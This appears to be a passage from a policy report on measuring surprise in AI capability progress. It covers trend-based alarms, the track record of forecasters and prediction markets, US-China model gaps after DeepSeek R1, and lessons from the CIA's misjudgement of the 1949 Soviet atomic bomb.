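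The cumulative count gives three alarms instead of five, but it still responds to ordinary progress. At 15 points a year, a developer on trend gains 5 points every four months. To detect surprise, the analyst can subtract the expected step from each gain and keep a running total of what is left. The total never goes below zero, so a slow year doesn't offset a later surge. Factories use a method of this kind, called CUSUM, to notice when a machine is slowly drifting out of adjustment.

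If the six models come out three months apart, the expected step is 3.75 points, and each release adds 0.25 to the total, which is 1.5 after all six. If they come out two months apart, the expected step is 2.5 points, and each release adds 1.5. The total then reaches 6 with the fourth release, eight months after the start, and sets off the alarm even though no single step was large.

This comparison again depends on a trend line. If the trend rises 1.25 points a month but the analyst assumes 1 point, the running total will reach 5 after 20 months of ordinary progress. The comparison is also slow, since it took eight months to detect a developer moving at 1.6 times the usual pace. An official would therefore do best to use it alongside the predecessor comparison, which can catch a single large jump on the day of release.

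## Using the predictions of forecasters and experts

Forecasts of AI capabilities pooled from many outsiders have often been too low, and in the largest tournament they did no better than extending the trend in past scores. But they seem more neutral than the baselines covered so far, which all come from past scores or from the companies themselves. The forecasters don't build the models, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, and they can allow for things that a line through old scores ignores, such as a shortage of chips. They also usually state probabilities, so an official can see how unlikely a result seemed beforehand.

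### From a question to a baseline

An organiser starts with a question and a resolution rule for what evidence will settle it. For example, the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* includes a test, a score and a deadline. It attracted 293 forecasters and resolved as "no".

A forecasting question's resolution rule can decide the answer even when nobody disputes the facts. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. But the Clay Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to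 AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A question about whether AI would help prove the hypothesis in 2026 should therefore resolve as "yes", while one about whether it would win the prize that year would probably resolve as "no".

Each forecaster gives a probability, or probabilities for a range of outcomes, and the organiser combines the answers. The method of combining them affects how unexpected a result seems. Suppose five people put the chance that a model will pass a hacking test at 2%, 4%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 21%. If the organiser counts the two lowest forecasts double because those forecasters have the best records, the weighted mean is 16%.

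Combining ranges involves a similar choice. If one forecaster's 90% range is 150 to 158 and another's is 158 to 166, averaging the endpoints gives 154 to 162. Averaging the two bell curves gives a wider range, about 151 to 165, which reflects the forecasters' disagreement. A score of 164 would be a surprise only under the first method. Surveys add another step, because respondents usually give just a few points on a curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a full distribution to each person's answers before pooling them, and that both steps require judgement.

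Organisers can score the results with the same rules that work for a developer's forecasts. A prediction market pools and scores forecasts through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, traders treat the event as about 30% likely.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The first well-documented failure came from a contest that machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In summer 2021, the forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30, 2022. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their central forecasts with the results.

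| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to roughly double, but it rose sevenfold. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025. Both the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the pooled forecasts. The adversarial CIFAR-10 result fell short of the forecast, which suggests that the forecasters weren't pessimistic about everything.

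Part of the surprise came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result if he had not been limited. But for MATH, he was 90% sure that the score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

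The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, even though AI would have been just as capable.

### The largest tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. About half were experts in the relevant fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

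| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four of these errors, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

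Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits simple rules, so the comparison may understate how well forecasters do on AI questions. The result is still a reason to doubt that a panel of forecasters adds much to a trend line, which costs far less.

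### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better in a later survey that looked only one year ahead. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the medians with what happened.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
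| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores make the FrontierMath forecast look more impressive than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model raised that score to 24% soon afterwards. The forecast for SWE-bench was too high. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

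Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on the hacking test. Some had noted that the test was hard but hadn't worked out what the trend implied. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. That error matters more to an official than being a few points off on a coding test.

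Who is asked affects the forecast as much as how their answers are pooled. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of its respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. FRI's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is broader. It has surveyed several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month since 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting on that panel in August 2025 that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI Digest's less representative respondents had expected 40% a year earlier, which was closer to the actual score of 94% by September 2026.

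### Mathematics and time horizons in 2026

Few experts foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. They disagreed widely, with the top quarter at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

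Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus's forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. A median date doesn't directly measure how surprising a result in 2026 was, but if the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over nine years is about 7% a year, or just under 1% for the last six weeks of 2026. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a somewhat earlier proof.

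Time horizons were easier to predict but still grew faster than forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that opened on April 20, when the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours long. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

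The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run average for its 50% horizon. If it doubled every 129 days, the faster rate since 2023, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 6 hours by the end of December, as Todd forecast. The panel's median was low largely because it followed the older trend.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake despite coming third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. A few weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra guessed on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. A curve fitted to the January forecast puts the chance of 100 hours or more at only about 1%.

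Progress on other tasks was less surprising. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten forecasts in August and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and practical organisation were roughly on track. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had given about a 20% chance. An official who applied the same correction to every forecast would have overestimated AI's ability to organise events.

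### A result with less than a 4% chance

The clearest admission of surprise came from people who expected very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In forecasts the AI Futures Project had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

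Expressing surprise as a tail probability lets an official compare a surprise about research speed with one about a test score, even though they are measured in different units. If the forecast had been a normal distribution, a tail probability of 4% would mean the result was about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

A 4% event isn't extraordinary by itself, but this figure is stronger evidence of surprise because it came from the group's most aggressive model, so the other models must have given the event a probability of 4% or less. The group also revised its forecasts after METR's report. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on AI fully replacing human AI researchers before 2029, but after the report all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027.

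However, the estimate of 1.7 rests partly on METR's guess about what caused the acceleration. As with test scores, this uncertainty makes the result less surprising. Suppose a forecaster expects a speed-up of 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.23. They would then give a 4% chance to a true value of 1.7 or more. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of an estimate that high rises to about 14%.

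The 4% also came from a model, and modelers should allow for the chance that their model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. An official could fairly tell another government that well-informed forecasters had not expected the result, but should add that the measurement is uncertain and that the forecast depended on its assumptions.

### Asking in advance what a result would mean

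Forecasters can also say beforehand what they would conclude from a given test result. METR and FRI tried this in a pilot study with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as large an increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

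The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared under this assumption. The superforecasters' median odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the experts' hardly changed.

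Many forecasters and experts already expected AI to beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench by 2027, so neither group would have learned much from it. Forecasters had said in advance that a high score would barely change their minds, even though it might look dramatic in the press. A government could use answers like these to decide which tests deserve its attention.

The two groups still disagreed widely about how such an acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a chance below 0.5% and the median expert a chance above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

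With only 18 participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians a lot. METR warns that answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and that participants seemed to interpret "acceleration" in different ways. The experts also weren't a representative sample of the field. The method is worth copying on a larger scale, but these percentages are too unreliable to use in a rule.

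### Stale forecasts and missing information

A careful forecast can still be out of date, and even people who revise their views tend to do so slowly. LEAP twice asked its panel to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. That pace may be reasonable for a question about 2040, but people forecasting next year's test scores need to update much faster.

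Prediction market prices can change within days, though perhaps by too much. After the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on whether another famous problem, P versus NP, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low and the jump was an overreaction. An official therefore has to use the price on a date before the result, and that date has to be fixed in advance.

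AI forecasters could update every day at little cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the superforecasters' median. However, professional forecasters still beat the bots in Metaculus's tournament this spring, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. AI forecasters can also be badly overconfident. Mowshowitz describes a case in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

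Outsiders' biggest handicap is that they can't see unreleased models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, had to estimate how much AI was speeding up research from evidence such as Anthropic's staff surveys and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. LEAP's time-horizon forecast had a similar problem. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was partly predicting when METR would publish a result for a model that already existed.

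### Badly worded questions

Some forecasting questions become hard or impossible to score because the world changes. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. Cotra had made a forecast about whether AI could write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. By August 2026 AI was solving real open problems, but some people doubted that it could explain its proofs well enough for publication, so even Cotra found the forecast hard to score.

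A confusing question can also mislead the people who report the results. An early LEAP survey asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later judge that AI progress had been "rapid". FRI first reported the answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" may think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. FRI corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

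### Forecasts with legal effect

Most of these forecasters had little reason to be dishonest, because nothing important depended on their answers. If a law required a company to notify its government whenever a model beat the forecasters' 95th percentile, the company would gain from a higher forecast. If the forecast came from a market with only $20,000 at stake, and a notification would delay a product worth millions, the company could buy contracts until the price rose and treat its losses as a business expense. People who wanted more notifications would have a reason to forecast low.

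Honest insiders are also a problem. Employees who know a test result and bet on it make the market price more accurate, but judged by that price, the gain would count as expected even though foreign governments knew nothing about it.

A fixed panel is safer than an open market because the organiser can exclude people who work for developers and use the median to limit how far any one person can move the result. The panel must be chosen before anyone knows the score. Otherwise, an official could choose between a group like AI Digest's and one like LEAP's to get the answer they wanted. The resolution rule also needs a tester who will publish the score, since a company could otherwise prevent a gain from being judged unexpected by not reporting it.

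### Correcting for past bias

Many forecasts have been too low, but raising them all by the same amount might improve accuracy only a little. In the 2025 survey, results on the four benchmarks scored in percentages were on average 6.5 points above the median forecasts. Adding 6.5 points to each forecast would have cut the average size of the errors only from 10.1 points to 9.8, even though the 6.5 points were calculated from those same results. The errors would have been smaller on Cybench and OSWorld but larger on FrontierMath and SWE-bench.

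Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so correcting their new forecasts for past errors may adjust for the same error twice. After the 2022 forecasts proved too low, Steinhardt made new predictions for June 2023. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the new forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Shifting those forecasts upwards to allow for the previous year's error would have made the MATH forecast worse. Todd similarly reports better forecasts after recognising that progress had moved to a faster trend. But forecasters may not adjust enough. Cotra raised the January forecast above the long-run trend, and it still proved too low within weeks.

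Older forecasts don't support adjusting all predictions in the same direction either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias in one direction.

Widening the ranges is a better-supported correction, because forecasters have missed in both directions. Suppose a panel's 90% ranges have contained the result only 70% of the time. If its errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 1.6 times as wide. In the invented example from the start, the outside forecasters' range of 150 to 158 becomes roughly 148 to 160. The chance of a score of 160 or more rises from 0.7% to about 6%, so the gain is still surprising but much less alarming.

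An official should shift the centre of a forecast, as well as widening it, only if the same panel has missed in the same direction on the same kind of question for several years, and should set the size of the shift before the next result is known. Forecasts about hacking and mathematics may soon have such a record. Until then, it is better to report the original forecast alongside the widened one, so that another government can see how much of the surprise depends on the correction.

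## What the world's best models can do and what a state expected of its rivals

Most forecasts of AI progress are about the best score any model will reach, whoever builds it. Governments also have expectations about what particular countries can build, and a country can exceed them without its model setting a record. An official who hears that a foreign model was unexpected should check separately whether it can do something no earlier model could and whether it can do more than the official's own government thought that country could achieve.

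| | Other governments expected it of that country | Other governments did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the world frontier | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | A Chinese model that clearly beats every US model (hypothetical) |
| Does not move the frontier | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025; the first Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's capability index, 4 points above GPT-5's score from three and a half months earlier, in August 2025. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of about 4 points was expected over that period. US companies had also built every record-setting model on the index since 2023. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the best model in the world, but neither its score nor its country of origin was much of a surprise.

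A new record means that an ability exists which nobody had before, so every government may need to prepare for it. A rival that catches up has an ability that others already had, but a different state now controls it. The surprise in that case is easiest to express as a difference between two lags:

surprise about a rival, in months = expected lag behind the frontier − observed lag

### DeepSeek's R1

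On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The release helped push down the chipmaker Nvidia's share price by about 17%, and many people called the release a "Sputnik moment" for American AI.

Most of the evidence for what Washington expected is recollection. According to Tom's Hardware, White House AI adviser David Sacks said people had thought Chinese models were years behind, then realised they were only months behind. Telecomlive's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race* reports that in 2024 Schmidt had put the US lead at two to three years.

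R1 did not advance the frontier on Epoch AI's index. It scored 139.3, about three months of progress behind the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1, which was released five weeks earlier. (The two scores come from slightly different versions of the index, but scores for models that appear in both differ by only a few tenths of a point.) Sacks told Fox News, in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, that the US lead was three to six months. Fist, in testimony to Congress, put DeepSeek about eight months behind and called the comparison with Sputnik technically misleading.

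If the baseline is Schmidt's estimate of a two-to-three-year lag, and the true lag was three to eight months, R1 came 16 to 33 months earlier than expected. That is a far larger surprise than Claude Mythos Preview's 7-month lead on hacking tests, though R1 could do little that o1 couldn't.

OpenAI had made a better estimate. Before it released its first reasoning model, it told officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within that range. But OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told a conference that the company had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to catch up, The Washington Times (2025) reported. An official who assumed that the estimate referred to American rivals therefore had no baseline for China.

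Much of the shock in the markets was about cost, because DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, for about $6 million. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that this was roughly on trend. The cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the best US models in effective spending. On those figures, a model like V3 would be about eight times cheaper to train than the US models of a year before. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. In his account, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

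Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had an obvious motive to play down the achievement. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the conclusion depends mainly on the fourfold rate, which he described as a guess. If costs had been falling only twofold a year, the expected saving would have been fourfold.

Specialists may have been less surprised than the government. In a Hoover Institution interview (Economy and Zegart 2025), the political scientist Amy Zegart recalled a meeting at Stanford a couple of weeks after the press coverage began. None of the AI faculty there were surprised, she said, because they had followed DeepSeek for years, but R1 had surprised investors and the CIA. This is weak evidence, since the professors were speaking after the event. Still, DeepSeek had published its research and had released V3 a month before R1,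 so an agency could have made a better estimate without spying.

### Estimates of the gap since R1

The US government has since started to measure the gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the models as behind their US counterparts in performance, cost and security. GovConExec's *NIST Review* notes that CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with systems that included GPT-5. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so the evaluation doesn't show how far behind R1 was on its release.

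Later evaluations measured the lag in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched models that were two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released in June.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese lag |
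|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |

The two figures for V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of the benchmarks were not public. On one private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 60%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 92%. CAISI's 8-month figure is more credible than DeepSeek's, though CAISI is part of a government that also has a stake in the answer.

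Some people give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as effectively closed, with the top US model ahead by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But only differences between scores are meaningful on a rating scale, as on Epoch AI's index. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, or 37% lower. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every rating, V4 Pro would be only 20% lower, but the difference would still be 460 points, which gives GPT-5.5 more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

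A lag in months has a different fault, because it shrinks when the leader speeds up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would have been a lag of seven months. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the US, but a lag between countries can shrink in the same way. A government could conclude that its rival was catching up when the gap in points hadn't changed, so it should record both figures.

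The same government can also hold several estimates at once. Donald Trump said the US led China in AI by a lot, but experts told PolitiFact the lead was a matter of months, and Sacks had said three to six months the previous June. A foreign diplomat trying to learn what the United States expected of China could have picked any of these.

What happened with R1 partly happened again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington at a model that might rival the best American systems. This time the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had results within a week, though only for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated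 attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best US models. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws, the best US models achieved the most serious result, running their own code on the target, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none. K3 therefore gave Washington little reason to revise its view of the frontier in hacking, whatever the model could do in other areas.

The gap may have narrowed again since then. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of one closed US model within 93 days. But K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index, so the 93 days don't measure its lag behind the frontier.

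### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers may have caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month. In November, the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cited an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

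Neither side has published a figure for how much distillation contributed to the narrowing of the gap, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Amodei took no position on distillation in R1's case but pointed out that users could see only o1's final answers. DeepSeek therefore couldn't have copied o1's reasoning directly from its ordinary outputs, though it could have trained on those answers or on other models' outputs.

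K3's poor hacking results fit the distillation theory better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. US companies' safeguards may block most requests for exploits, leaving a copier with few examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, lagging less in hacking than in general ability.

A government's expectations should depend on why the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed. If the main reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, Chinese models should keep following US releases by a few months. They should fall further behind if US companies stop releasing their best models, because Chinese companies couldn't train on the outputs of models they can't access. A Chinese model that matched an unreleased US one would then be a much bigger surprise than DeepSeek's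 R1 was. If Chinese companies mostly rely on their own research, withholding US models would make less difference.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, long before US intelligence had thought likely. The test did not advance the world frontier, since the United States had built an atomic bomb four years earlier.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the Office of Reports and Estimates, the intelligence office responsible. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. More analysis had made the estimate more precise but less accurate, and the office repeated it five days before the Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that the office repeated it again three weeks after the test, when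 other parts of the government were already analysing the fallout.

The analysts used the American bomb project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one the US had started in December 1942. They added the time the US had then needed to build a bomb, and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet one. But the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked, including German scientists, stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

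The analysts were also confident that the Soviets were short of uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys and believed that Western export controls were keeping equipment out. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

Analysts had good evidence against the shortage. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Total US production was 3 to 5 tons a year, and the only use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal. Analysts calculated from the shipments that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but set the calculation aside because their estimate of Soviet reserves was too low to support a project of that size.

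Two months after the test, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the agency had not been surprised, because it had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly true if the baseline is mid-1950, 10 months after the test, but the error was 46 months if the baseline is mid-1953. Hillenkoetter had picked the more flattering date, but even that date does little to support his claim that the agency was not surprised. The 1948 text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was even "remotely possible", so the test came when the CIA had given it almost no chance.

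The timing of the Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, only nine months after the first American one, also shocked the US, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

Estimates of Chinese AI before R1 may have had some of the same faults. People who treated chip export controls as a firm limit made an assumption similar to that of the analysts who trusted the uranium figures. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training a model to reason would work. But the Soviets hid their programme, while DeepSeek published its methods, so the misjudgement of Chinese AI is harder to excuse.

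### Why good evidence often fails to warn

Political scientists have studied such failures since the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which are clues to what an opponent is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. The US had plenty of signals before the attack. They look obvious in hindsight because we now know which mattered, but at the time each also fitted other explanations.

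With AI, much of the noise comes from developers' own announcements. An official who believed DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro would have reported a gap of 2 months, while CAISI found a gap of 8 months. After a few such false alarms, officials may be tempted to ignore the next announcement, even if it is accurate.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, less often from analysts, and seldom from the people who collect it. Leaders read ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe. Betts also doubted that reforms could fix this. An agency that lowers its threshold for warning will miss less but raise more false alarms, and its readers will stop heeding its warnings.

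Bitterfeld fits Betts's emphasis on prior beliefs better than it fits Wohlstetter's account, although here the analysts themselves were at fault. They picked the signal out of the noise and understood it, then rejected it because it conflicted with their uranium estimate. Collecting more intelligence would not have helped. It might have helped to write down in advance what evidence would make them abandon the estimate, as METR asked participants in its forecasting study to do for AI.

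The system that detected the Soviet test had already produced 111 false alarms, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. Aircraft carried filters that could pick up radioactive debris, and the alert on September 3 was the 112th. The system still worked because an alert led only to more sampling and laboratory analysis, and the government announced nothing until several laboratories agreed. A sensitive public test of foreign AI models could work the same way, provided that a high score leads to a second test before any diplomatic message.

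### Unreleased models

Nearly all estimates of the gap between countries use released models. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the frontier covers only those, so its eight-month gap is the time between two releases. Suppose a US company finished the comparable model two months before releasing it, while DeepSeek released V4 Pro as soon as it was ready. The companies would then have reached that capability ten months apart. If DeepSeek had waited two months and the US company had not, the gap would be six months.

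Secrecy also makes ordinary progress look like a jump to outsiders. Suppose a company improves its internal models by 1.25 points a month but releases nothing for a year, then publishes a model 15 points better than its last one. Its staff have seen steady progress. If other companies raised the public frontier by 5 points in the meantime, a foreign government that watched only that frontier sees it rise 10 points in a day, equal to 8 months of progress at 1.25 points a month.

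Something like this happens on a smaller scale with most important releases. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI briefed US officials about its reasoning work before the public heard of it. The same gain can therefore be routine for the company, expected by US officials and a shock to Chinese officials. METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly narrowed this difference in knowledge because of the redactions.

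The best public models are a worse guide to a leader's capabilities than to those of a follower that releases its best models. If Chinese companies continue to publish their weights soon after training, the US can test nearly everything they have, but China has no such access to the strongest American models. China will therefore tend to underestimate the US lead until a release corrects its estimate, and it may then mistake a delay in releasing the model for a deliberate surprise.

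### A public baseline or a national one

Two governments can calculate a public baseline, such as the trend in released models' scores, and get the same answer without revealing any intelligence. But this baseline would have missed R1, because R1 was below the frontier. That may be acceptable if the only purpose of a warning is to tell others about new dangers. A government that also worries about who has a capability needs a second baseline for each country.

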